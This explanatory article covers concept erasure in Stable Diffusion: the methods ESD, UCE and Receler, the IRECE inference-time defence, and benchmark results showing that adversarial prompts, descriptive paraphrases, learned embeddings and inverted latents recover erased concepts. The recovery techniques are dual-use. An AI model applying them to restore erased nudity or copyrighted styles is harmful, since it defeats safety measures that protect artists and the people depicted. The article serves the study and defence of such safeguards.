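# Inference-time defences for concept erasure in diffusion models

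## How image models draw a concept, and two ways to stop them

Concept erasure changes a text-to-image model so that it no longer draws one chosen concept, called the target concept. The target may be an object such as an airplane, a film character, a living painter's style, or a kind of content such as nudity. Erasure is needed because developers train these models on huge collections of captioned pictures from the web, which include copyrighted art and pornography.

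The most direct remedy is to remove the unwanted images from the training data and retrain, but this works poorly for the compute it takes. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on filtered data. It still produced 417 images with exposed body parts from 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Filtering the finished images takes far less compute, but any user can switch the filter off because Stable Diffusion's code is public.

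Concept erasure acts on the model rather than its training data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts the methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing, and intervention at inference time, when the trained model is generating a picture. Fine-tuning and closed-form editing, together called weight-level erasure, change the model's stored parameters (its weights) to produce an erased model. An inference-time module leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes as the picture forms. How the model forms a picture determines what either approach can affect.

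### From noise to picture

This section uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model from 2022, as its example because researchers built and tested the best-known erasure methods on it. The model has three parts: an autoencoder that compresses and decompresses pictures, a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, and a denoising network, called a U-Net, that sits between them.

The compression came from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them often took hundreds of GPU-days. Rombach and colleagues first train an encoder that shrinks each side of the picture by a factor f, then do all the diffusion on the smaller version. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses f = 8, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which takes 786,432 numbers to store, becomes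 a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, or 16,384 in total. This grid is called the latent. Any defence that changes only one region of the picture depends on the latent keeping the picture's layout, so that a dog in the lower left of the picture is also in the lower left of the latent.

To teach the network to denoise, its trainers spoil clean latents with known amounts of noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that the field still uses:

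x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Here x_0 is the clean latent, ε is random Gaussian noise of the same shape, and x_t is their mixture at step t. ᾱ_t (read "alpha-bar") falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t runs from 1 to 1000. It is the product of 1 − β over all steps up to t, and Ho and colleagues raise β evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, x_0 has a weight of about 0.95 at step 100 and ε has a weight of 0.32. At step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and by step 1000 almost nothing of x_0 remains. Stable Diffusion also uses 1000 steps, but with different constants.

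The network takes x_t, the step number and the encoded prompt c as input, and learns to predict the noise ε. The training loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise.

Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, x_T, and removes a little at a time. The usual procedure is the one that Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, proposed, known as DDIM. Write ε̂ for the network's prediction at step t. DDIM first solves the noising formula for the clean latent, with ε̂ in place of the unknown true noise:

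x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

That is a guess at the finished picture, and early on a poor one. So DDIM does not stop there. It mixes the same predicted noise back in, at the lower level that belongs to the next step s:

x_s = √ᾱ_s·x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_s)·ε̂

The network then looks at x_s and makes a better guess. Since the formula works for any s below t, the procedure can skip most of the thousand steps. Fifty is a common choice, which puts s twenty below t each time. (Readers who turn to the DDIM paper will find ᾱ_t written there as α_t.)

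No new randomness enters after the start, so for a given prompt the starting latent fixes the final image completely, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) also stresses. Song and colleagues noticed that runs from the same starting latent, but with different numbers of steps, produce pictures with similar high-level features. A starting latent that looks like static can therefore determine much of what the picture will contain. Between steps, the latent is an ordinary array of numbers that a program can read and overwrite.

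Left like this, the model follows its prompt rather loosely. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, tightens the connection. During training the caption is now and then replaced by an empty one, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At generation time the network makes both predictions, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

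ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + g·[ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

Here ∅ is the empty prompt and g is the guidance scale (Ho and Salimans use w = g − 1). The bracketed term is what the prompt adds to the prediction, and g multiplies it. A usual setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. Higher scales increase fidelity but reduce variety. If the user's prompt is itself empty, the bracketed term is zero and guidance has no effect, so the image depends only on the starting latent and the weights.

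### How a word reaches a place

The prompt acts on the latent through cross-attention, a type of layer that recurs throughout the U-Net. In the form that Rombach and colleagues used, it computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, produce the queries Q, keys K and values V. The queries come from the picture, one vector for each place in the grid. The keys and values come from the text, one of each for every token (a word or a piece of a word). For each place, the layer compares the query with every token's key, which gives each token a score. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key, and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The place then receives the sum of all the tokens' values, multiplied by these weights.

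The softmax is taken over the words in the prompt, separately for each place in the image. With the prompt "a dog on a beach", a place in the lower left may give most of its weight to "dog" and a place higher up to "beach". Keys and queries determine where a word has its effect, while the values carry what it contributes. In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) also find this division in newer transformer-based image models.

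A word's cross-attention map shows the weight that each place on the grid gives to that word. It is bright where the word has a strong influence and dark elsewhere. People working on image editing noticed early that these maps follow the shapes in the picture. *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) uses them to preserve a photograph's structure during an edit, and must store a separate map for every denoising step because the map changes as the picture forms. The map also differs from layer to layer, since the U-Net works at several resolutions.

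Self-attention, in which places in the picture attend to one another, also helps to draw a concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word. Self-attention contributed car features in both cases, so the network can draw a car even when the prompt doesn't name one.

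### Two ordinary tools that bypass the prompt

Most people steer these models with words, but two popular tools use other inputs.

A learned embedding is an artificial word. Suppose someone wants pictures of their own dog, for which no dictionary word exists. Textual Inversion starts with one or a few photographs of the dog. It adds noise to them, has the network predict that noise using a prompt that contains a placeholder, and adjusts only the placeholder's vector, not the model's weights, until the predictions are good. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested erased models with such vectors, adjusting each one 1,500 times. The finished vector goes into later prompts like any other word and passes through the same keys and values, but it need not lie near the vector of any real word.

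Inverted latents are used to edit existing pictures. Adding random noise to a photograph and denoising it again tends to lose details, so DDIM inversion runs the deterministic step backwards. It uses the two formulas above with s higher than t, so each step adds predicted noise instead of removing it. Ordinary denoising of the resulting latent produces something close to the original photograph. The match is not exact because each backward step uses the noise prediction from the level below. An editor can then denoise the latent with a changed prompt to get the same scene in, say, a different season. The latent already contains the photograph's content, so the prompt doesn't have to supply it.

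Weng and colleagues found that both tools can bring an erased concept back, although neither was made as an attack. The way the three best-known erasure methods work partly explains this.

### Erasing the concept from the weights

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues. It turns guidance against the concept and trains the result into the network. The aim is a new distribution of pictures in which each picture x becomes less likely the more it looks like an example of the concept c:

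P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c|x)^η

The exponent η sets the strength. Bayes' rule and a standard link between probabilities and noise predictions turn this aim into a training target:

target = ε_old(x_t, ∅) − η·[ε_old(x_t, c) − ε_old(x_t, ∅)]

The bracketed term is the one from classifier-free guidance, with a minus sign in front. Training uses two copies of the model, one trained and one frozen. The trained copy produces a partly denoised latent from the concept's name. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that latent twice, with the name and without it, and these two predictions give the target. Each update adjusts the trained copy's weights slightly to bring its own prediction for the name closer to the target. After a thousand updates, the name steers the image away from the concept. The method needs the concept's name but no example images.

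The effect of ESD depends largely on which weights it trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which ties the erasure closely to the wording of the prompt. This suits erasing an artist's name, because other artists' styles survive nearly intact. ESD-u trains all the other layers and suppresses the concept more globally. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for nudity, since many prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it. On the 4,703 prompts mentioned earlier, ESD-u cut the number of exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

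Whole objects were harder to erase. Across ten object classes, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures on average, down from 78.2%, but recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. The classifier still recognised the erased "church" in 54.2% of pictures; the model had removed the crosses but kept the buildings. For nudity, raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of erased cases from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects grew from 7% to 34%.

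UCE, or Unified Concept Editing, does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit only W_K and W_V, the two matrices that turn text into keys and values. They draw up a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to preserve, and look for the matrix W that minimises

Σ_E ‖W·c_i − v_i‖² + Σ_P ‖W·c_j − W_old·c_j‖²

Each c is the text vector of a concept. The target v_i is whatever the old matrix produced for a harmless substitute: "art" for a painter's name, the empty prompt for nudity. The first sum makes the forbidden word behave like its substitute, and the second holds everything on the preserve list where it was. This is a least-squares problem, the kind that fits a line through points, and it has an exact solution:

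W = (Σ_E v_i·c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old·c_j·c_jᵀ)·C⁻¹, where C = Σ_E c_i·c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j·c_jᵀ

Computing it takes less than a minute. Later versions, including *Empty SPACE* (2026), add a small term that guarantees C has an inverse. *Empty SPACE* also makes the edited matrices sparse. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues could erase about 100 artists at once before image quality deteriorated. The FID score, a distance between generated and real pictures, was 14.49 for the original model, 15.09 with 100 artists erased and 72.40 with 500 erased.

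The formula also shows which text vectors the edit barely affects. The difference between the new and old matrices changes the output for any text vector u by Σ_E (v_i − W_old·c_i)·(c_iᵀ·C⁻¹·u). The last bracket roughly measures how much u has in common with the erased word. If they have little in common, the edited model processes u almost as the original did. This can happen with a learned embedding or the vectors of an empty prompt.

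In *Receler*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) similarly criticised methods that edit only the text side, because a model that has lost "car" may still draw jeeps. Their method adds a small network, called an eraser, after every cross-attention layer, where it can correct the visual features. Together the erasers have 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net. They are trained on ESD's target while the original weights stay frozen, but they become part of the model, and Kim and Qi group Receler with fine-tuning methods.

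Receler adds two ideas. The first is a mask, made during training by setting the target concept's cross-attention map to one wherever it is at or above a threshold τ and to zero everywhere else. Training penalises any eraser output outside the mask, so the erasers learn to leave the rest of the picture alone. The second idea is adversarial training, which alternates between two steps. First, an optimiser searches for extra prompt vectors that make the erased model predict the same noise as the original model did for the concept, while the erasers stay fixed. Then the erasers train to resist those vectors, which are now held fixed.

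Huang and colleagues measured each component's contribution using paraphrased prompts that often describe the object without naming it. When they trained the whole network on ESD's target, a detector still found the object in 39.4% of the pictures. Training only the erasers lowered this to 34.9%. Adding the mask penalty lowered it to 26.3%, and adding the adversarial vectors as well lowered it to 17.6%. Adversarial training without the mask penalty reached 20.9% but did more harm to other objects, which the detector found in 76.2% of their pictures, compared with 82.1% for the full method.

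These three methods date from 2023, with some conference versions appearing in 2024. Newer methods have since overtaken them, but they remain the standard points of comparison. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) still used ESD and UCE as baselines. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which treats erasure in flow-matching models (a newer relative of diffusion models) as reward optimisation, also includes ESD among its baselines. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps UCE because UCE needs no retraining and fits any architecture whose cross-attention projections are linear. Weng and colleagues tested their run-time defence on three erased models, one for each of these methods.

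All three methods learn or compute their change from text. ESD's loss always uses the concept's name as the prompt, UCE solves for a list of text vectors, and Receler's adversary searches only among prompts. None of them accounts for a starting latent that already contains an airplane and comes with no prompt. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their erasure was permanent and that users could not get around it even with access to the weights. That was a fair contrast with a filter that anyone can delete, but it was too strong as a claim about every possible input.

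### Intervening while the picture forms

An inference-time module is code that acts during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. Early examples changed the prompt or the guidance formula. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a term to guidance that pushes the prediction away from unsafe content. SAFREE shifts the prompt's vectors away from unsafe directions before passing them to the U-Net. Stable Diffusion users could do something similar themselves with a negative prompt, which lists things to steer the image away from.

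For artists' styles, at least, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion worked less well than erasing the concept from the model's weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. Imitations by the unaltered model averaged 3.21, compared with 2.22 for negative prompts, 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 1.12 for ESD-x, which changes the weights. The study was small, covering five artists or series, and was run by ESD's inventors.

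A later kind of module works on the latent itself, and on one part of it. It performs three operations.

1. **Detect.** At some point in the denoising, the module checks whether the target concept is appearing. It can do this even when the user's prompt never mentions the concept, because the module supplies the word itself: it passes the current latent through the network together with the concept's name and reads off the cross-attention.
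2. **Locate.** It turns that reading into a region of the grid, usually a mask of ones and zeros made with a threshold, as in Receler's training.
3. **Disrupt.** It changes the latent inside the region, and denoising carries on from the altered version.

A single computation can both detect and locate the concept, since an all-zero mask leaves the latent unchanged. The designs differ most in the third operation, changing the masked region. IRECE, the module that Weng and colleagues published with their benchmark, overwrites the region with new random noise at one chosen step, while other modules steer it towards different content.

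The module has the advantage that it can act on a concept however it was introduced, because a plain word, a learned embedding and an inverted latent all end up as numbers in the same 64 by 64 grid. Its success depends on whether the attention map picks out the right cells while the picture is still mostly noise. As with the safety filter, a user who runs the model on their own machine can delete the module, so it protects only where someone else controls the code.

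## Deciding which inputs the defence must withstand

The operator of a hosted model decides which inputs users may send. Some services accept only written prompts. Others also let users personalise the model with a learned embedding or upload a picture to edit, in which case generation may start from an inverted latent. Weng and colleagues built M-ErasureBench around these three types of input and tested erased models on each before adding any run-time defence. Erasure that worked fairly well against written prompts failed badly against learned embeddings and inverted latents, although the worst figures are also the hardest to interpret.

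### How M-ErasureBench works

The target concepts are the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small labelled pictures: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Weng and colleagues applied ESD, UCE and Receler to Stable Diffusion v1.4. For each class they used five short prompts, such as "A photo of" followed by the object's name, or the name alone. They ran each prompt with 30 random seeds, which gave 150 pictures per class and 1,500 per test.

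The reference pictures were the unerased Stable Diffusion model's outputs for the same prompts. Weng and colleagues fitted one learned embedding to each picture and computed one inverted latent from each. None of the references were photographs or copyrighted art, and the results could differ for a picture that the model would never have produced.

The score is the concept reproduction rate (CRR), the percentage of generated pictures in which a detector finds the target concept. The detector, GroundingDINO, looks for whatever object a text label names. On plain prompts the unerased model has a CRR of 96.1%, which serves as a practical ceiling. Weng and colleagues don't report how often the detector finds a target in pictures that don't contain it. Such false alarms matter most when detection rates are low. In a test of celebrity erasure in *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026)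 looked at all eight pictures in which a face recogniser had found Taylor Swift after three kinds of text attack, and judged that none resembled her.

With 150 pictures per class, sampling error makes a class rate near 50% uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, and the average over all ten classes uncertain by two or three.

Embeddings and latents come either from the erased model itself (the white-box setting) or from the unerased model (the black-box setting), in which case the erased model only generates the final picture. For inverted latents, Weng and colleagues also varied the prompt, using an empty prompt, "image", "object", or the target's name. The table gives the average CRR over the ten classes, in per cent.

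| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, black-box, altered references | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Inverted latent, white-box, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
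| Inverted latent, white-box, "image" | 70.7 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| Inverted latent, white-box, "object" | 55.7 | 47.9 | 56.9 |
| Inverted latent, white-box, target's name | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
| Inverted latent, black-box, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted latent, black-box, "image" | 40.7 | 58.9 | 44.8 |
| Inverted latent, black-box, "object" | 53.1 | 36.9 | 54.4 |
| Inverted latent, black-box, target's name | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

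### Prompts

All three methods cut the average plain-prompt rate by at least 69 points, but the results varied widely between concepts. "Automobile" still appeared in 44% to 59% of pictures, depending on the method, while UCE and Receler brought "bird" down to about 3%. Weng and colleagues suggest that automobiles vary too much in appearance to suppress easily. The erased model may instead be drawing other vehicles that the detector accepts as automobiles.

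The adversarial prompts came from Ring-A-Bell, an automated attack that searches for wording likely to bring a concept back. They more than doubled ESD's rate and doubled UCE's. Receler's average didn't change, presumably because its training already includes a search for adversarial prompt vectors. But the attack brought back automobiles in 78.9% of Receler's pictures and never brought back a cat, deer or horse, so anyone erasing a single concept needs the figure for that concept rather than the average.

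Users can also get around an erased name without an attack, by describing the object. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested this on 79 everyday objects. It reports the share of pictures without the target, so the figures here are subtracted from 100% to match CRR. When the prompt named the object, it appeared in 10.3% of ESD's pictures and 17.4% of UCE's. With a long description that avoided the name, the rates rose to 38.3% and 26.2%. The rate for MACE, a 2024 method that also edits cross-attention, rose from 1.4% to 29.5%.

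Descriptions are less of a threat when the unerased model can't follow them. Wei and colleagues found that even the unerased model drew the right celebrity from a long description only 7.5% of the time.

### Learned embeddings

A learned embedding fitted on the erased model defeats ESD and UCE about nine times in ten, because the fitting tends to find what the erasure left intact, and UCE leaves a lot intact. The attack succeeds less often against Receler, at 56.0%, but Receler's adversarial training doesn't cover everything the fitting can find.

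Vectors fitted on the unerased model transfer less well. They were never adjusted to avoid the erasure, and some probably lie so close to the real word that the erasure blocks them too. But this doesn't reliably protect ESD or UCE. When Weng and colleagues added slight random noise to the reference pictures before fitting, the black-box rates rose by 33 points for ESD and 19 for UCE, but by less than three for Receler.

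*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in tests on ten objects and three art styles, using classifiers instead of a detector. The classifiers recognised the target in 4.4% of UCE's pictures with plain prompts and in 71.2% with learned embeddings. The rate rose from 3.6% to 65.9% for ESD-x, and from 1.0% to 31.8% for ESD-u, which trains the layers outside cross-attention. STEREO, a 2025 method that combines adversarial search with further training, held the rate to 6.3%, but the classifiers recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.8% of its pictures, compared with 75.0% of UCE's.

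### What an inverted latent with an empty prompt tests

The highest rates in the benchmark come from inverted latents with an empty prompt. In the white-box setting, all three erased models exceed 92%, and adversarial training makes no difference. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the link between text and image without fully removing the concept. IRECE also makes its largest reductions in this setting, so it matters what the test measures.

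There is a less alarming explanation, which follows from the formulas for guidance and DDIM. It is an inference, and Weng and colleagues did not test it. With an empty prompt guidance has no effect, which leaves a deterministic process that nearly undoes the inversion. Suppose that inversion takes the latent from level t up to a noisier level s, and denoising then brings it back down. Substituting one DDIM formula into the other gives the amount by which the latent misses its starting point:

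miss = k·[ε(x_s, ∅) − ε(x_t, ∅)], where k = √(1−ᾱ_t) − √(ᾱ_t·(1−ᾱ_s)/ᾱ_s)

The factor k depends only on the noise schedule. The bracket is the difference between the network's predictions at two neighbouring noise levels, which is usually small. Small misses can add up over fifty steps, but nothing in the formula depends on whether the network can generate an airplane. For example, a network that always predicted zero noise would be useless for generating images, but it would have no miss and would return every picture perfectly.

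Real networks come close to this extreme. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that even a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing about the target, can return a recognisable version of the inverted picture. A CRR above 90% may therefore come more from the picture the user already has than from any knowledge left in the weights.

The same formula would account for the gap between the two settings. In the black-box setting, the unerased model makes the predictions as noise is added, and the erased model makes them as noise is removed. The miss then includes whatever the erasure changed about predictions for an empty prompt. ESD's rate falls from 92.9% to 57.3% and Receler's from 94.4% to 79.0%, which suggests that both methods changed those predictions. UCE's rate stays at 95.2%.

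UCE is the clearest case, because it seems to reproduce the reference pictures. Its edit should barely change the vectors of an empty prompt, so with no prompt a UCE model should behave almost exactly like the original. The class figures fit this well. In the black-box test, UCE's rates for bird, dog and truck are identical to the unerased model's rates on plain prompts, which are the rates for the reference pictures. Seven of the ten classes differ by less than 1.34 points, and the largest difference is 4.7 points, for ship.

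A similar reason may explain why UCE reaches 91.2% in the white-box setting even when the prompt names the target. If UCE's substitute for the name is close to an empty prompt, guidance nearly cancels again and the picture survives the round trip.

Weng and colleagues also computed latents with Stable Diffusion v1.5, which has the same architecture as v1.4 but a different training history, and gave them to the erased v1.4 models with an empty prompt. The CRR was 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. They write that these rates are consistently higher than in the ordinary black-box test, because the mismatch produces latents outside the regions where erasure training suppressed the concept. The rates were higher for ESD and Receler, but UCE's was 17 points lower. The round-trip explanation predicts a fall for UCE, since the two networks now differ, but does not explain why the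 other two rose, so neither explanation accounts for all three results.

### Evidence that the weights still matter

If inversion could return any picture from any network, the test would be worthless. Several results suggest that it isn't.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, examined the starting latent as well as the finished picture. Ordinary generation draws its starting noise from a known Gaussian distribution, so one can compute how probable any latent is. They reasoned that if a model had forgotten churches, only an improbable latent should produce one. They measured how far the latents for pictures of an erased concept lay from the normal range and divided this by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 means that the latents for the erased concept are as probable as those for ordinary photographs. Across nine erasure methods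 and six concepts, the highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many erased models scored about the same as the unerased one.

Rusanovsky and colleagues consider the objection that inversion accepts any picture equally. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result, and a model with "church" erased still roughly reproduced the scrambled picture. However, the scrambled picture needed a less probable latent and was reproduced less accurately, so they argue that the measure does respond to how natural a picture is for the model. That is a fair answer to the objection, but they did not test a model that had never learned about churches. Such a model might reproduce a church about as well as any other building, so without that comparison a ratio near 1 is weak evidence that the erased model retains the concept.

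Lu and colleagues obtained a stronger result by having the unerased model carry out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and various erased models finish the pictures. Classifiers recognised the target in 42.7% of the pictures finished by the UCE model and 32.5% of those finished by the ESD-u model, but in only 1.1% of those finished by a model trained with gradient ascent, which directly makes the concept's pictures less likely. All the erased models received the same kind of partly denoised picture, so the difference must come from their weights. Some of the difference may be due to general damage, since classifiers recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of the gradient-ascent model's pictures.

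*VisualErase* provides the most direct evidence. Xiang and colleagues retrain the model, both with the prompt and with an empty one, to denoise a noisy picture of the target towards an edited version without it. They then use the *TINA+* test to try to recover the concept without text, with a safeguard against the trivial reconstructions described above. Van Gogh's style and nudity appeared in none of the retrained model's pictures, and Taylor Swift appeared in 6%. For the unerased model, the rates were 76% for Van Gogh's style, 42.4% for nudity and 100% for Taylor Swift.

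They also trained partial versions on Van Gogh's style. When they retrained only the predictions made with a prompt, the test still recovered the style 66% of the time. Retraining only the empty-prompt predictions cut this to 2%. When they kept the full training objective but changed only the keys and values in cross-attention, which are the part of the network that UCE edits, recovery was still 46%. Training only self-attention brought it to zero. These results support the explanation for UCE given above. So does their nudity test, where UCE's rate of 41.5% was almost the same as the unerased model's.

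The same group designed both the test and the defence, so an outside replication would help. Their result shows that weights can block recovery without text. But a model with a high rate hasn't necessarily kept the concept, because a model trained to redirect such pictures would also fail to copy them. On an inversion test, a low rate is more informative about the weights than a high one.

### Whether copying counts as a failure

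The argument about knowledge may matter little to someone running an editing service. Weng and colleagues include inverted latents because editing tools use them as starting points for new pictures. A user might upload a picture of a film character and ask for the same character on a beach. The upload supplies the character, but the erased model still produces a new picture of it.

An editor rarely leaves the prompt empty, so the rows with words in the prompt are closer to this use. With the prompt "image", guidance no longer cancels, but the concept still returns about half the time. Black-box rates run from 40.7% to 58.9%, well above the plain-prompt rates. However, these one-word prompts don't specify an edit, and CRR measures only whether the target is present. It doesn't distinguish an airplane left where the user put it from one the model has redrawn in a new scene. A benchmark for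 editing would need real edit instructions, a measure of how far each result differs from the upload, and a comparison with the unerased model run on the same latents. Weng and colleagues do not report that comparison.

### Choosing what to defend against

A service that accepts only text is the easiest to defend. It draws the starting noise itself and takes no vectors from users, so it can ignore the embedding and latent results. It still has to withstand descriptions and adversarial wording, and should test both on the concept it is meant to block, because the classes differ so much.

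The risk from personalisation depends on where the embedding is fitted. If users fit an embedding to the public Stable Diffusion model and upload it, the black-box rows apply. Weng and colleagues say white-box access to embeddings is rarely realistic, which is true for outsiders. But a service that takes a user's photographs and fits the embedding on its own erased model creates the white-box setting itself, even if the user never sees the weights, so the relevant rates are 56% to 91%.

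The same is true of editing, where a service would normally invert the upload on the model it runs. The operator also has to decide whether returning the user's own content counts as a failure. For a common object it probably doesn't, and a defence tuned to the empty-prompt test would target the wrong problem. For sexual images of a real person, any output that contains the concept is unacceptable, even if the concept came from the upload. The empty-prompt rates then matter in full, and the operator should also screen the upload before generation.

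## Finding where the concept is with cross-attention maps

IRECE disturbs only the regions its mask selects, so if the target is an airplane, a misplaced mask leaves the airplane intact and damages something else. The module supplies the target's name itself and derives the mask from the cross-attention maps for that name.

### From a word to a mask

Weng and colleagues generate pictures in 50 denoising steps and intervene at the eleventh, t* = 781. The latent is still mostly noise at that step, because Stable Diffusion's noise schedule gives the clean picture a weight of about 0.21 and the noise a weight of about 0.98.

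The module passes this latent through the U-Net with the target's name as the prompt and keeps the cross-attention weights, which takes one extra pass. Stable Diffusion's text encoder always returns 77 vectors: a start marker, the prompt's tokens, an end marker and padding. The markers and padding matter because the softmax divides the attention at each position among all 77 vectors. If the name's vector were the only one, its weight would be one at every position, and the map would not show where the concept is.

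Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, on grids of 64, 32, 16 or 8 places a side. The module enlarges the name's map from each layer to a common size, adds the maps together and compares the total at each place with the localisation threshold τ:

A = Σ_ℓ Upsample(A_ℓ)

M(i, j) = 1 if A(i, j) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

In a made-up example with two layers, layer 1 has a 2 by 2 grid, with weights of 0.05 and 0.10 in the top row and 0.30 and 0.10 in the bottom row. Layer 2 has a 4 by 4 grid. The simplest way to enlarge layer 1's grid to match is to copy each weight into a 2 by 2 block.

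| Row | Layer 1, enlarged | Layer 2 | Sum | Mask at τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 0.05 0.10 0.10 | 0.02 0.03 0.05 0.04 | 0.07 0.08 0.15 0.14 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 0.05 0.10 0.10 | 0.04 0.10 0.06 0.05 | 0.09 0.15 0.16 0.15 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 0.30 0.10 0.10 | 0.15 0.40 0.20 0.05 | 0.45 0.70 0.30 0.15 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 0.30 0.10 0.10 | 0.12 0.35 0.12 0.02 | 0.42 0.65 0.22 0.12 | 1 1 0 0 |

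The mask covers four places in the lower left, partly because of the coarse layer. In row 3, layer 2 gives more weight to the third place (0.20) than to the first (0.15), but layer 1 adds 0.30 to the first and only 0.10 to the third, so the first enters the mask instead of the third. Coarse layers also add weight to places next to the object. In the real network, one place on the 8 by 8 grid covers 64 places of the latent.

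### The unstated scale of the threshold

The sum can reach at most 2 with two layers and 16 with 16 layers, so a threshold of 0.4 means something quite different in each case. Weng and colleagues set τ to 0.4 without mentioning any rescaling between the sum and the threshold. Their poster for the paper shows the same sum and doesn't give a scale either.

If the module compares the raw sum with 0.4, a place needs an average weight of only 0.025 per layer to enter the mask. A place that divided its attention evenly among the 77 vectors would already give the name a weight of 0.013. Each layer has eight attention heads, which compute separate maps. If the module adds up the heads instead of averaging them, a place with evenly divided attention would pass the threshold, and the mask could cover most of the picture.

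A relative scale is more plausible. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, had already enlarged, added and thresholded attention maps to show which parts of a picture each word influences. Their threshold is a fraction of the map's highest value, and the best fraction they tried was also 0.4. On that scale, the highest value of 0.70 in the example above would give a cut-off of 0.28, and the mask would grow to five places. If the module kept an absolute cut-off of 0.4 but averaged the two layers instead of adding them, no place would reach the cut-off and the mask would be empty. The published τ means little without a scale, so anyone who reimplements IRECE has to choose one and then tune τ again.

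### How closely the maps follow objects

Tang and colleagues tested their maps on 200 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 in which annotators had outlined the objects by hand. They scored each mask by intersection over union, which is the area the mask and the outline share divided by the area they cover together. For common objects in pictures made from realistic captions, their masks averaged 0.648, compared with 0.204 for a mask covering the whole picture and 0.829 for Mask R-CNN, a network trained to outline objects.

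A score of 0.65 still leaves a lot of error. If an object covers 100 places and the mask is the same size, they overlap in about 79. The mask misses the other 21 and covers 21 places outside the object.

IRECE's masks are probably less accurate than those of Tang and colleagues, because it uses the maps from only one early denoising step. Tang and colleagues added up the maps from all 30 steps once the picture was finished, and found that all the steps and layers contributed to accuracy. Weng and colleagues don't compare IRECE's masks with outlines of the objects, so the masks' actual accuracy is unknown.

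Early maps also tend to be broad. In *SPARE*, Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026) plotted the map for "truck" over 20 steps and found that it became sparser during denoising. They also found that changing the prompt from "fox" to "dog" halfway through generation still produced a dog, but changing it from "green apple" to "red apple" after 5 of 30 steps had no effect on the colour. A map for "dog" at IRECE's step, a fifth of the way through, may therefore mark an animal that could still become a fox. This applies mainly to pictures that start from random noise, since an inverted latent already encodes the animal.

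*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026) instead runs two passes at every denoising step, a preliminary one to collect attention maps and a second to suppress the concept. The masks narrow to the concept as the image forms. This adds a pass to every step, whereas IRECE adds one in total. The method takes all its maps from a single block of the U-Net, on a 32 by 32 grid, so it doesn't need to combine resolutions.

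Shi and colleagues read the attention maps of words in the user's prompt whose vectors resemble the target. An empty prompt would leave little or nothing to read. IRECE supplies the target's name itself, which is the better design for inverted latents, and a module could do the same at several steps.

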